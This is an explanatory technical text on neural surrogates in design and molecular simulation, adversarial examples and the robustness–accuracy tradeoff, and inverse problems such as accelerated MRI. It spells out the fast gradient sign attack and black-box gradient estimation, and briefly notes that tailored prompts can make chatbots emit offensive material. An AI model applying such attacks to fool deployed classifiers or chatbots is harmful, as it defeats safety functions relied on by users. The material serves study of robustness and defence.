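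Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed glider wings this way in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*. Their surrogate, NeuralFoil, approximates the aerodynamics program XFoil and runs about a thousand times faster. The method raised the average glide from 24 m to 60 m, and across all the tasks it typically finished in 47 minutes. Three search methods that don't use slopes reached only 33 to 39 m with a four-hour limit, because they had time to try just 11 to 79 designs. The team scored all the final wings with XFoil, so the gains don't depend on the surrogate's predictions.

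### Small value errors, large slope errors

A surrogate can predict a function's values well but its slopes badly. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its values by at most 0.001, but it changes the slope by $\cos(1000x)$, which ranges between −1 and 1. If the true design objective is $x^2/2$ and the surrogate has this added term, the surrogate's slope is $x+\cos(1000x)$. Between −1 and 1, the surrogate has about 320 local minima, while the true objective has one. An optimiser that starts at 0.9 and takes small steps to minimise the surrogate will stop near 0.9, although the true minimum is at 0.

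A limit on how fast the slope can change prevents this. Suppose the surrogate's error is never larger than $\varepsilon$, and the slope of the error changes by at most $M$ per unit of $x$. If the error has slope $s$ at some point, the slope needs a distance of at least $s/M$ on either side to fall to zero. Over that stretch, the error changes by at least $s^2/M$. It cannot change by more than $2\varepsilon$ in total, so away from the ends of the range

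$$s\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon M}.$$

For the sine wave, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $M=1000$, so the bound is 1.4. With $M=1$, it would be 0.045. A small Lipschitz constant does not give this guarantee, because it limits the slope, not how fast the slope changes. A ReLU network has no finite $M$ if its slope jumps anywhere.

Another remedy is to train on derivatives as well as values, as *Efficient PDE-Constrained optimization under high-dimensional uncertainty using derivative-informed neural operators* (2023) proposes. The loss then includes the error in the derivatives, so the simulator has to supply derivatives for each training example. *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator* (2025) shows theoretically that small value errors are often enough to make the surrogate's objective accurate, but that its optimum can still be in the wrong place unless the derivative errors are small too. *Shape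 Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) extends the method and its error bounds to problems where the shape itself varies.

### Why an optimiser finds a surrogate's errors

An optimiser also tends to choose designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. Suppose the surrogate scores 10,000 equally good candidates, each with an independent normal error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The candidate with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error, which averages about $3.9\sigma$, even though the surrogate is unbiased over the whole set. The average is $2.5\sigma$ for 100 candidates and $4.9\sigma$ for a million. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this a "selection tax" and prove that it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N}$ for $N$ candidates.

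The overestimate is smaller when the candidates differ in true quality. If true quality is also normally distributed, with three times the standard deviation of the errors, the winner of 10,000 looks only about $1.2\sigma$ better than it is. Similar designs also tend to have similar errors, so 10,000 variants of one wing give far fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a large error.

A surrogate model's errors usually grow away from its training data, and an optimiser that follows the model's slopes can easily go there. *Deep Generative Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (2025) describes the resulting designs as adversarial, because they score well on the surrogate and badly in reality. Affinita and colleagues deliberately allowed this in a short-landing task by dropping their method's usual requirement that the surrogate be confident wherever the glider will fly. The predicted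 objective, which was being minimised, fell from 192 to 160, but the wing's upper surface crossed its lower one, and XFoil failed to converge at 92% of the operating points near the flight path.

A test on random designs can miss errors that a search will find. Suppose the surrogate badly overrates one design in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random designs will miss all such designs about 90% of the time, while a search through 10,000 will come across at least one about 63% of the time and may well select it. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend testing the selected designs, by repeatedly drawing a set of candidates, using the surrogate to choose among them, and checking the choice with a true evaluation. Over 432 fitted surrogates, the rank correlation between this test and actual search performance was at least 0.8, while for the usual accuracy score, $R^2$, it fell as low as 0.33. The argument doesn't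 depend on the task, but the figures may differ for wings, since these tasks involved choosing settings and architectures for neural networks.

### Checking the chosen designs

The most reliable remedy is to run the full simulation on the designs that matter. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (Lei, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an efficient way to do this. A network predicts the whole flow around a wing, and a conventional solver starts from that prediction and corrects it until it satisfies the flow equations to a set tolerance. A bad prediction then mainly makes the run slower, as long as the engineer rejects runs that don't reach the tolerance.

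For wing sections near the speed of sound, this made the solver 5.8 times faster than starting from a uniform flow. For three-dimensional wings, the median time fell from 472 to 89 seconds. In a drag-minimisation task, correcting only the four most promising candidates in each round cut the total time from 14.1 hours to 0.82 hours, and the final drag was only slightly higher than when the solver corrected every candidate. These speed-ups are much smaller than NeuralFoil's thousandfold one, but they include the time spent correcting the surrogate.

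The uncorrected network made errors that would matter in practice. One design had to keep its pitching moment coefficient above −0.092. The network predicted −0.09181, but the full simulation gave −0.09226, so an error of only half a percent made a failing design appear to pass. The network even predicted negative drag for one candidate design for a Mars drone, whose thin wings were far from the training data.

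A trust region limits how far the optimiser may move between checks. The optimiser proposes the design that the surrogate predicts is best within a set distance of the current one, and the full simulation evaluates it. If the simulated improvement is close to the predicted one, the optimiser accepts the design and may extend the distance. If the simulated improvement is much smaller, the optimiser reduces the distance. Smoothness justifies this method when the surrogate's values and slopes match the simulation's at the current design, because the surrogate's error then grows slowly with distance.

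An uncertainty penalty replaces the predicted quality $\hat f(x)$ with $\hat f(x)-\kappa\,u(x)$, where $u(x)$ is the surrogate's estimated uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets how heavily that uncertainty counts against a candidate. The penalty helps only if $u$ is larger where the errors are larger. In the example with 10,000 equal candidates, $u$ is the same for all of them, so the penalty doesn't change their ranking. Affinita and colleagues' confidence requirement works similarly, and with it the surrogate's median error on the final wing was 3.5%. Yao, Gardner and colleagues also keep the search in regions where the surrogate is reliable, and they adjust the strength of this constraint as the search proceeds (*Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, 2024).

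*Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations* (2026) cautions that predictions good enough for early design may not be reliable enough for certification or for an aircraft's aerodynamic load databases.

### Forces from a single energy

Simulations of atoms depend even more on accurate slopes. The potential energy $E(r)$ of a group of atoms depends on their positions $r$, and the forces on them are the downhill slope of that energy, $F=-\nabla E$. The standard quantum-mechanical method, density functional theory (DFT), computes both, but its computing time grows with the cube of the system's size. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a much faster surrogate for DFT. In molecular dynamics, a program computes the forces, moves every atom a tiny step, and repeats this up to millions of times.

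A network can predict the energy and differentiate it to get the forces, or it can predict the forces directly. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that differentiation takes two to three times as much computation as direct prediction. But directly predicted forces may not be the gradient of a single energy, in which case moving the atoms around a closed loop can release energy. For example, an extra force $(-cy,cx)$ on an atom in a plane adds $2\pi cR^2$ of energy every time the atom goes anticlockwise around a circle of radius $R$. A simulation with such forces can heat up with no physical source of heat.

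*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) measures this defect with the Jacobian of the forces. For a true gradient the Jacobian is symmetric, because the order of the two derivatives of $E$ doesn't matter. The measure is the size of the Jacobian's antisymmetric part divided by the size of the whole Jacobian, so it is zero for conservative forces. The paper's custom direct-force model for liquid water scored 0.004, yet in a simulation of an isolated box of water it heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model, heated it about ten times faster.

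A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature, only partly solves the problem. A thermostat that acted strongly on every atom held the correct temperature but slowed diffusion about fivefold, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces. A gentler one that controlled only the total kinetic energy kept the average temperature in the ORB simulation within 1 degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

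Direct forces are still useful if a conservative model corrects them. Bigi and colleagues trained one network to predict forces both directly and from the energy gradient. Their simulation used the direct forces at every step and applied a correction from the energy gradient every eighth step. The results were almost identical to those of a fully conservative simulation, and the run took only about 20% longer than one using direct forces alone. Bigi and colleagues also expect the defect in direct forces to shrink as models become more accurate.

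### A smooth energy

Taking the gradient of an energy is not enough either, because the program moves atoms in finite steps and can step across a kink or a jump. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, quote a bound on the drift in total energy for the usual stepping method:

$$|\text{drift}|\le C\,\Delta t^2+C_N\,\Delta t^N\,T.$$

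Here $\Delta t$ is the time step, $T$ is the simulated time, and $N$ is how many continuous, bounded derivatives the energy has. The first term does not grow with $T$. The second term does, but for a small time step it stays tiny if $N$ is large and the derivatives, which determine $C_N$, are not too large.

Their potential, eSEN, therefore avoids several common shortcuts. Many networks use only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours, so the energy can jump when one neighbour replaces another. eSEN includes every neighbour within 6 Å (0.6 nanometres) and gradually reduces each one's influence to zero as it nears that distance. The team changed one design choice at a time, trained each version on the same data, and simulated metals that were not in the training set.

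| Version of eSEN | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) | Conserved energy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 17.0 | 44.0 | Yes |
| Different distance functions (Bessel) | 17.7 | 44.8 | Yes |
| No fading at the cutoff | 17.6 | 44.7 | No |
| Limited number of neighbours | 17.3 | 44.1 | No |
| Direct forces | 18.7 | 43.6 | No |

The direct-force version fails even though it has the lowest force error here, while the Bessel version passes with the highest. An engineer who compared only test errors could easily choose a model that is useless for long simulations.

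The sine-wave problem arises in practice when a program calculates how a crystal vibrates. The program displaces an atom slightly and divides the change in force by the displacement, so a shorter displacement magnifies any small, rapid errors in the force. ORB's average error in vibrational entropy was 476 J/K/mol with a displacement of 0.01 Å and 34 J/K/mol with 0.2 Å. The larger eSEN model had an error of 13 J/K/mol.

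Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Design*, introduce a test of smoothness that takes about 40 minutes, against 40 hours for the simulations whose stability it helps predict. The test stretches and compresses one bond at a time and compares how abruptly the predicted and true forces change. Enlarging their network from 3.8 to 60 million parameters more than halved its force error but made it less smooth far from the atoms' resting positions. They then broadened the network's distance functions and made its attention respond more gradually, which improved smoothness by more than half with no loss of force accuracy. Their direct-force model was smoother on this test than the comparable conservative one, but its energy drifted a great deal, so engineers need to test smoothness and energy conservation separately.

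Even a smooth surrogate inherits the errors of its training data. In *MatCalc*, Liu, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested potentials trained on two versions of DFT against laboratory measurements. Across eight properties of solids, the median errors were at most 7% for potentials trained on the more accurate version, but up to 22% for those trained on the other.

### Constraints from known physics

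Engineers often know something about the right answer in advance and can build it into the model. For example, a car's stopping distance rises with speed. A car decelerating at 5 m/s² stops in 40 m from 20 m/s and in 62.5 m from 25 m/s. If a model gets those two values right and is monotonic, meaning here that its output never falls as speed rises, its error at any speed between them is at most 22.5 m, whereas an unconstrained model's error there could be any size.

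One way to guarantee this is a min-max network:

$$g(x)=\min_k\max_j\,(w_{kj}^\top x+b_{kj}),\qquad w_{kj}\ge0.$$

Each linear piece can only rise with $x$, and taking maxima and minima preserves that. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) notes that $g$ is therefore monotonic whatever parameter values training produces. Penalising violations during training is easier but doesn't guarantee monotonicity. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) also describes a third approach, which trains an unconstrained network and then verifies that it is monotonic. Guaranteeing monotonicity need not reduce accuracy, since *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that suitably designed networks can approximate any monotonic function.

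Constraining a model's output to only rise with its input causes errors when the real quantity can also fall. A wing's lift rises with its angle to the airflow until the wing stalls, after which the lift falls. A model that can only rise must underestimate the peak or overestimate the lift after the stall, however much data it has.

Building a symmetry into a network can help when the problem has that symmetry and cause errors when it doesn't. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, so a network with that symmetry built in doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. But a digit classifier that ignores half-turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) calculate the minimum error that a wrong symmetry causes. In one example, two inputs that occur 30% and 40% of the time have different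 labels, but the symmetry forces the classifier to give both the same answer. Even the best possible classifier gets the rarer one wrong, so its error rate is at least 30%.

To enforce a conservation law, a network can end with a projection layer, which moves the raw output $\hat y$ to the nearest point that satisfies the law. For linear constraints $Ay=b$ with independent rows, the corrected output is

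$$y=\hat y-A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}(A\hat y-b).$$

If the true answer satisfies the constraints, this step never increases the Euclidean error, but may barely reduce it. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) tests a constrained model that predicts traffic on 318 road links. Without constraints, the predicted flows into and out of a junction differed by 122 vehicles per hour on average. The constraints cut this difference to 0.0001, but the predictions were only slightly more accurate, because many wrong traffic patterns also balance at every junction. The benefit was larger in *Physics-constrained neural networks for surrogate modeling of lossless periodic structures* (2026), where building in conservation of light energy lowered the test error in every case.

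That constraint holds only for structures that absorb no light. Hamiltonian neural networks, which learn an energy function and keep it constant, have the same limitation because most machines lose energy to friction. *Efficiently Parameterized Neural Metriplectic Systems* (2024) trained such a network on two containers of gas that exchange heat, and reported "catastrophic failure" in its predictions even though the learned energy stayed constant. *Dissipative Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) instead uses one network for the part of the motion that conserves energy and another for the part that loses it.

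## Why can a tiny change of input change an accurate model's answer?

An optimiser that follows a surrogate's slopes tends to find the designs the surrogate gets wrong. Someone can deliberately make an image classifier fail in a similar way, by following the slope of its error with respect to the pixels. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) gives one for SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network trained on over a million pictures. SqueezeNet correctly classified a photograph as a golden retriever, but classified it as a cabbage butterfly after a change to the pixels too small for a person to see.

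Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attack keeps them fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which does this in one step:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

The sign of each partial derivative shows whether a pixel should become brighter or darker, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. An attacker who can't see inside the network can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the outputs.

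The method works on very simple models too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of pixels followed by a threshold, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test digits and 99% of adversarial ones. The attack changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. This change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

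### Aligned and random changes

Many small changes to a linear model's input can add up in its output. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour picture, and every weight has the same size $m$, with a plus or minus sign. If every number changes by $\epsilon$, up or down, and each change has the same sign as its weight, the output rises by $150{,}528\,\epsilon m$. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical change in output is $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,\epsilon m$, or about $388\,\epsilon m$. The aligned change moves the output about 388 times as much as a typical random one, although both alter every pixel by the same amount.

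This can happen even if the model's Lipschitz constant is small. With $m=1/388$, the constant is 1 in the Euclidean norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 1/255, a random change typically moves the output by 0.004 and an aligned change moves it by 1.5.

Random tests will practically never find the aligned change. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that random signs move the output by even ten times the typical amount is below $10^{-21}$. An engineer could test a billion noisy copies of the picture and almost certainly never see a larger movement than that, so passing a noise test does not establish worst-case stability.

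Training on noise has the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on pictures with random noise, and the classifiers still misclassified 86% and 90% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. A similar network trained without noise misclassified 89%, and one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 18%.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. Training on adversarial examples usually improved resistance to random changes as well as to attacks. Methods designed for random changes kept more accuracy on unaltered pictures but gave less protection against attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that the probability of an error under random changes is often the more practical measure, because many applications can tolerate a small risk. That seems right for changes such as sensor noise, which do not depend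 on the network's weights, but it does not hold when an attacker or an optimiser chooses the input.

### Competing explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this sensitivity to linearity. Designers choose activations such as ReLU partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train, and the arithmetic above applies approximately to such networks. Linearity would also explain why several networks often misclassify the same adversarial example, if networks trained for the same task learn similar weights.

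*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of its pieces, so the strict version of the explanation requires a picture and its adversarial version to lie in the same piece. The paper found that they lay in different pieces, which rules out the strict version. The line between them also crossed more pieces than lines in random directions did. But an output can rise a long way along a line even if its slope changes many times, so the linear case is still a useful rough guide.

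A second explanation appeals to high-dimensional geometry. It relies on a property called isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over most of the data. In the form used by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, a distribution in $d$ dimensions satisfies it if, for every bounded function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,

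$$P\big(|g(x)-\mathbb{E}[g]|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)},$$

where $c$ is a fixed number. Let $g(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that the model misclassifies, so that $L=1$. If the model's error rate is $\delta$, then $g$ is zero with probability $\delta$, and the inequality implies that the average distance is at most $\sqrt{2c\ln(2/\delta)/d}$.

For inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, $c$ is about 1. With 150,528 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the average distance from an input to the nearest misclassified one is at most 0.008, while two random inputs are about 1.4 apart. Nearly every input would therefore be very close to a misclassified one, however the model was trained.

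Natural pictures, however, are not spread evenly over a sphere. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so pictures vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 effective dimensions for ImageNet, and setting $d=40$ raises the limit from 0.008 to 0.5. The geometric argument also applies to any classifier with a 1% error rate, including a person, yet people are not fooled by these changes. Higham suggests using such results to find an assumption that a designer can break, for instance by reducing the effective dimension of the data.

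Third, networks may rely on features that predict the label well but are easy to alter. Suppose that pictures of one class contain a faint pattern that shifts each pixel value by 0.5/255, and pictures of the other class contain the opposite pattern. If each pixel value also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 20/255, a single value is almost useless for telling the classes apart. But added up over all 150,528 pixel values, the pattern is 9.7 standard deviations from zero, so a model that uses it is almost never wrong. Changing each pixel value by 1/255 is enough to turn one pattern into the other.

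Ordinary training favours unreliable features when they lower the average loss. This account needs high dimension too, but it also explains why networks become sensitive in particular directions, and why different networks trained on similar data share those directions. Some unreliable features are much more obvious. For example, the National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

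The fourth explanation is a shortage of data or capacity. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues for a simple model in which each class forms a Gaussian cluster. In this model, learning a robust classifier can take on the order of $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as learning an ordinary one.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke prove a precise version of the claim about capacity. Take $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and a model with $p$ parameters. Let $\sigma^2$ be the label noise, meaning the part of the labels' variance that the input cannot predict. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is below $\sigma^2$ by some amount $\varepsilon$, then with high probability

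$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the sign $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do, and that the parameters are not extremely large. It also requires some label noise, because otherwise the correct function might itself be smooth and simple enough for a small model to represent.

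The proof starts with one fixed function of Lipschitz constant $L$ and random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. By isoperimetry, the function is almost constant over most inputs, so it can rarely fit both the $+1$ and the $-1$ examples. The probability that it fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. Unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, it is very unlikely that any of them fits all the examples.

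CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If we ignore the hidden factors and set $\varepsilon/\sigma$ to 1, a model with 50,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. The minimum falls to 3.9 with 10 million parameters and to 1 with 154 million. Fitting the labels without limiting the Lipschitz constant takes only about 50,000 parameters. A constant of 1 probably requires fewer than 154 million parameters, since the effective dimension of the pictures is below 3,072.

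Bubeck and Sellke make a similar estimate for ImageNet of $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. They call this comparison highly speculative. The law gives only a minimum, so a large network can still be steep. The minimum also doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the network starts to fit the noise.

*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size. The proof relies on the fact that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ cannot change slope by more than $2L$ at a crease, which limits the network's effective weights however large its stored weights are. With three layers, a limit on weights is necessary, as Bubeck and Sellke showed by constructing a network with huge weights that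 breaks the law.

Wu and colleagues drop the assumption of isoperimetry and prove a weaker minimum of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any data in a bounded region. They also prove a minimum of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds however many parameters the model has. This second minimum matters mainly in low dimensions, because for 60,000 examples $n^{1/d}$ is 3 when $d = 10$ but only 1.004 when $d = 3{,}072$.

All these results concern functions with numerical outputs. Rescaling a classifier's scores can give them any Lipschitz constant without changing its answers. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different answer. It proves that a classifier with about as many parameters as examples must have a small average distance if it fits noisy labels, and that a large distance takes about $nd$ parameters.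 In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger distances and were more accurate on test pictures.

Engineers care about errors on new inputs, whereas the law concerns how closely a model fits its training data. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes some progress on it with a short argument. If an attacker can move an input by a distance $\rho$, a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ and training error $\hat R$ has a worst-case training error of at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho)^2$. On new data, no model can have a mean squared error below $\sigma^2$, whether or not an attacker changes the inputs.

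For example, with $\sigma^2=0.04$, $\hat R=0.01$, $L=1$ and $\rho=0.05$, the worst-case error is at most 0.0225 on the training data but at least 0.04 on new data. A smooth model that has fitted noise can therefore look much more robust on its training data than it is on new data. More and colleagues also find that the minimum Lipschitz constant stays of order $n^{1/d}$ when they consider all smooth functions together, but depends on $\rho$ when they consider only functions with low error. The law is therefore relevant to robust generalisation, but nobody has yet derived from it how many parameters a model needs to be robust on new data. The paper reports no experiments.

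### Accurate but unstable networks

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* that training can yield an accurate but unstable network even when a stable, accurate one exists. They construct classification tasks in which the correct label alternates between 0 and 1 as the first coordinate crosses a series of bands that narrow towards zero. In the data, a second coordinate is exactly zero for one label and a tiny positive number for the other.

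A small network can label every input correctly by using the second coordinate, but this feature is fragile because an attacker can change the answer by altering it slightly. To be stable, a network must follow the bands instead. The output of a ReLU network of fixed size can bend only a limited number of times along a line, so with enough bands the network must mislabel some of them. A larger network can follow them all.

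The theorem covers every ReLU network of the chosen size, so no loss function or training method can avoid it, adversarial training included. But it assumes that the developer fixes the network's size while the number of examples can be very large. The number required grows as

$$\big[(N_1+1)(N_2+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of neurons in hidden layer $k$. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons this is about a million. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 it is about $10^{45}$, far more than any data set contains. The tasks and data distributions are also specially constructed.

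The theorem therefore does not show that a deep network for recognising runways must be unstable. Real tasks may not resemble the constructed ones, and an algorithm might be able to find the stable networks if their size could depend on the data. A second theorem in the same paper gives some reason for caution, because it describes training problems for which a suitable network exists but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute it with probability above one half.

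### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most common defence. It replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss that an attack can find near each training example:

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

At each step, the program attacks the current network and then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. The attack is only an approximate search, so this training guarantees nothing about changes the attack missed.

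RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks built to resist small input changes. It uses AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, and also accepts stronger attacks tailored to a particular defence. Its main test allows each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 picture to change by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. In April 2026, the leading network classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly. An ordinary network classified 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. On CIFAR-100, the leader scored 75.22% on unaltered pictures and 42.66% on attacked ones.

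These results help to distinguish between the explanations. If geometry made adversarial examples unavoidable at this size, no training method could have raised the score far above zero, but a 2018 network with standard adversarial training reached 44%. That fits the idea that ordinary training selects fragile features. The 2024 network that still led in April 2026 is much larger and used 300 million extra synthetic pictures, so data and capacity evidently matter too. However, its error rate under attack is 26%, which is far too high for a safety function that has to withstand attackers.

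The scores are also upper limits, since a better attack can only lower them. One network's score fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under a tailored attack, and another's fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Four published defences on the list score below 1.5%.

### Fog, rain and blur

A camera on an aircraft will be exposed to bad weather far more often than to an attacker. The National Academies list rain, fog, snow, smoke and dust among the causes of vision errors. They add that learning methods tend to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. A network trained mostly on stop signs in clear weather may therefore fail on those in fog, and its error rate will rise where fog is common.

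A network can withstand every attack within a limit on pixel changes and still fail in light fog, because fog can change pixels by more than that limit. If light fog replaces 20% of every pixel with pale grey of value 0.8, a dark pixel of value 0.2 becomes 0.32. That is a change of about 31/255, nearly four times the limit in the CIFAR-10 test. A network that handles fog well can also fail under attack, so RobustBench uses a separate test, CIFAR-10-C, for common corruptions.

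Fog is easier to test systematically than pixel noise, because a few numbers can describe it. An engineer can render the same runway at many fog densities and check the error at each. Suppose density runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (opaque), and the estimated position changes by at most 1,000 m per unit of density. If the engineer tests at steps of 0.01, the estimate at any untested density is within 5 m of the estimate at the nearest tested one. These results depend on how accurately the model represents fog, and real fog is often patchy.

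### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robustly trained networks are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture.

| Test and largest allowed change | Correct, unaltered (%) | Correct, attacked (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
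| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

The figures are averages over all the models in each test, including old ones. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture. With exact matches only, the average loss ranges from 4 to 14 points.

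The faint-pattern example shows how robustness can unavoidably reduce accuracy. Suppose the pattern identifies the class almost perfectly, while the shapes in the picture identify it 95% of the time. A model that must withstand changes of 1/255 per pixel cannot rely on the pattern, so whatever the training method, its accuracy is limited to about 95%, about five points below that of a model that can use the pattern.

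Other tasks have no such conflict. If pictures with different correct labels are always more than $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest possible picture is always right and withstands every change smaller than $r$. People label photographs accurately without using invisible patterns, which suggests ordinary object recognition is closer to this case. The 2018 network on RobustBench scored 87% on unaltered pictures and 44% under attack, and the current leader does better on both. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a digit classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures from 0.94% to 0.84%.

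The evidence therefore suggests that present methods of making classifiers robust reduce accuracy, but it does not show that this loss is unavoidable in classification. For some inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements, accuracy and robustness provably conflict. An engineer choosing a robust classifier should compare it with the best ordinary model available for the task, since the lost accuracy affects every flight and attacks may be rare.

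### Changes in wording

The same question applies to language models, but a small change is much harder to define for text. "Hold short of runway 22" and "Hold short of runway 27" differ by one character but require different actions. "Wait before you reach runway 27" shares few words with the second instruction but requires the same action. To be safe and useful, a model has to respond to small edits that change the required action and give the same answer to rewordings that don't.

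Measuring distance between the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model doesn't solve this. Only certain lists correspond to real words, so a small region around one sentence may contain no other sentence. A second learned model could judge whether two sentences mean the same, but it would make its own errors. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that their theory suits transformers because it doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, but it still needs a meaningful distance between inputs.

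A more practical approach is to list changes that should not affect the answer, such as synonyms, reordered options or extra line breaks. Engineers can then measure how often a random sample of these alters the answer, or search for the one that makes the answer worst. Higham notes that tailored prompts can make chatbots produce offensive or sensitive material.

A language model's answer can also change when the input text stays the same. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 256 is 258, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore still gives 256, while adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

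The order in which a computer does a model's arithmetic can vary with the hardware and with how many requests it processes together, and a different order can change how the results are rounded. If two candidates for the next word have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word then depends on that choice. Engineers who want repeatable tests have to fix the order of the arithmetic as well as the model, its settings and the prompt.

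## When does a more accurate model have to be less stable?

Robust classifiers may not have to lose accuracy, but in some inverse problems accuracy and stability do conflict, and the cause lies in the measurements. An inverse problem is the task of recovering an object from incomplete or noisy measurements of it:

$$y=Ax+e.$$

Here $x$ is the unknown object, $A$ is the measurement process, $e$ is the noise and $y$ is the recorded data. A reconstruction method $\Psi$ estimates $x$ from $y$. The method is stable if a small change in $y$ changes the estimate only slightly.

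Accelerated magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is one example. An MRI scanner records Fourier coefficients, each of which gives the strength and position of one wave pattern in the image. Recording all of them takes a long time, so an accelerated scan records only some, and software estimates the image from those. Siemens Healthineers uses neural networks for this step in *Deep Resolve*, and its product page advertises brain scans accelerated by 70%. Patients benefit from shorter scans, but a radiologist may base a diagnosis on a detail that the scanner never measured.

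### What the measurements leave out

A 256 by 256 pixel image has 65,536 unknown values. A scan that collects a quarter of the Fourier coefficients provides 16,384 measurements, which leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing the data. These changes make up the null space of $A$, also called its kernel.

Other changes affect the data too weakly to be distinguished from noise. A problem with such changes is ill-conditioned. Sharpening a blurred photograph is a typical example. The blur nearly erases fine stripes, and any method that restores them also amplifies the noise.

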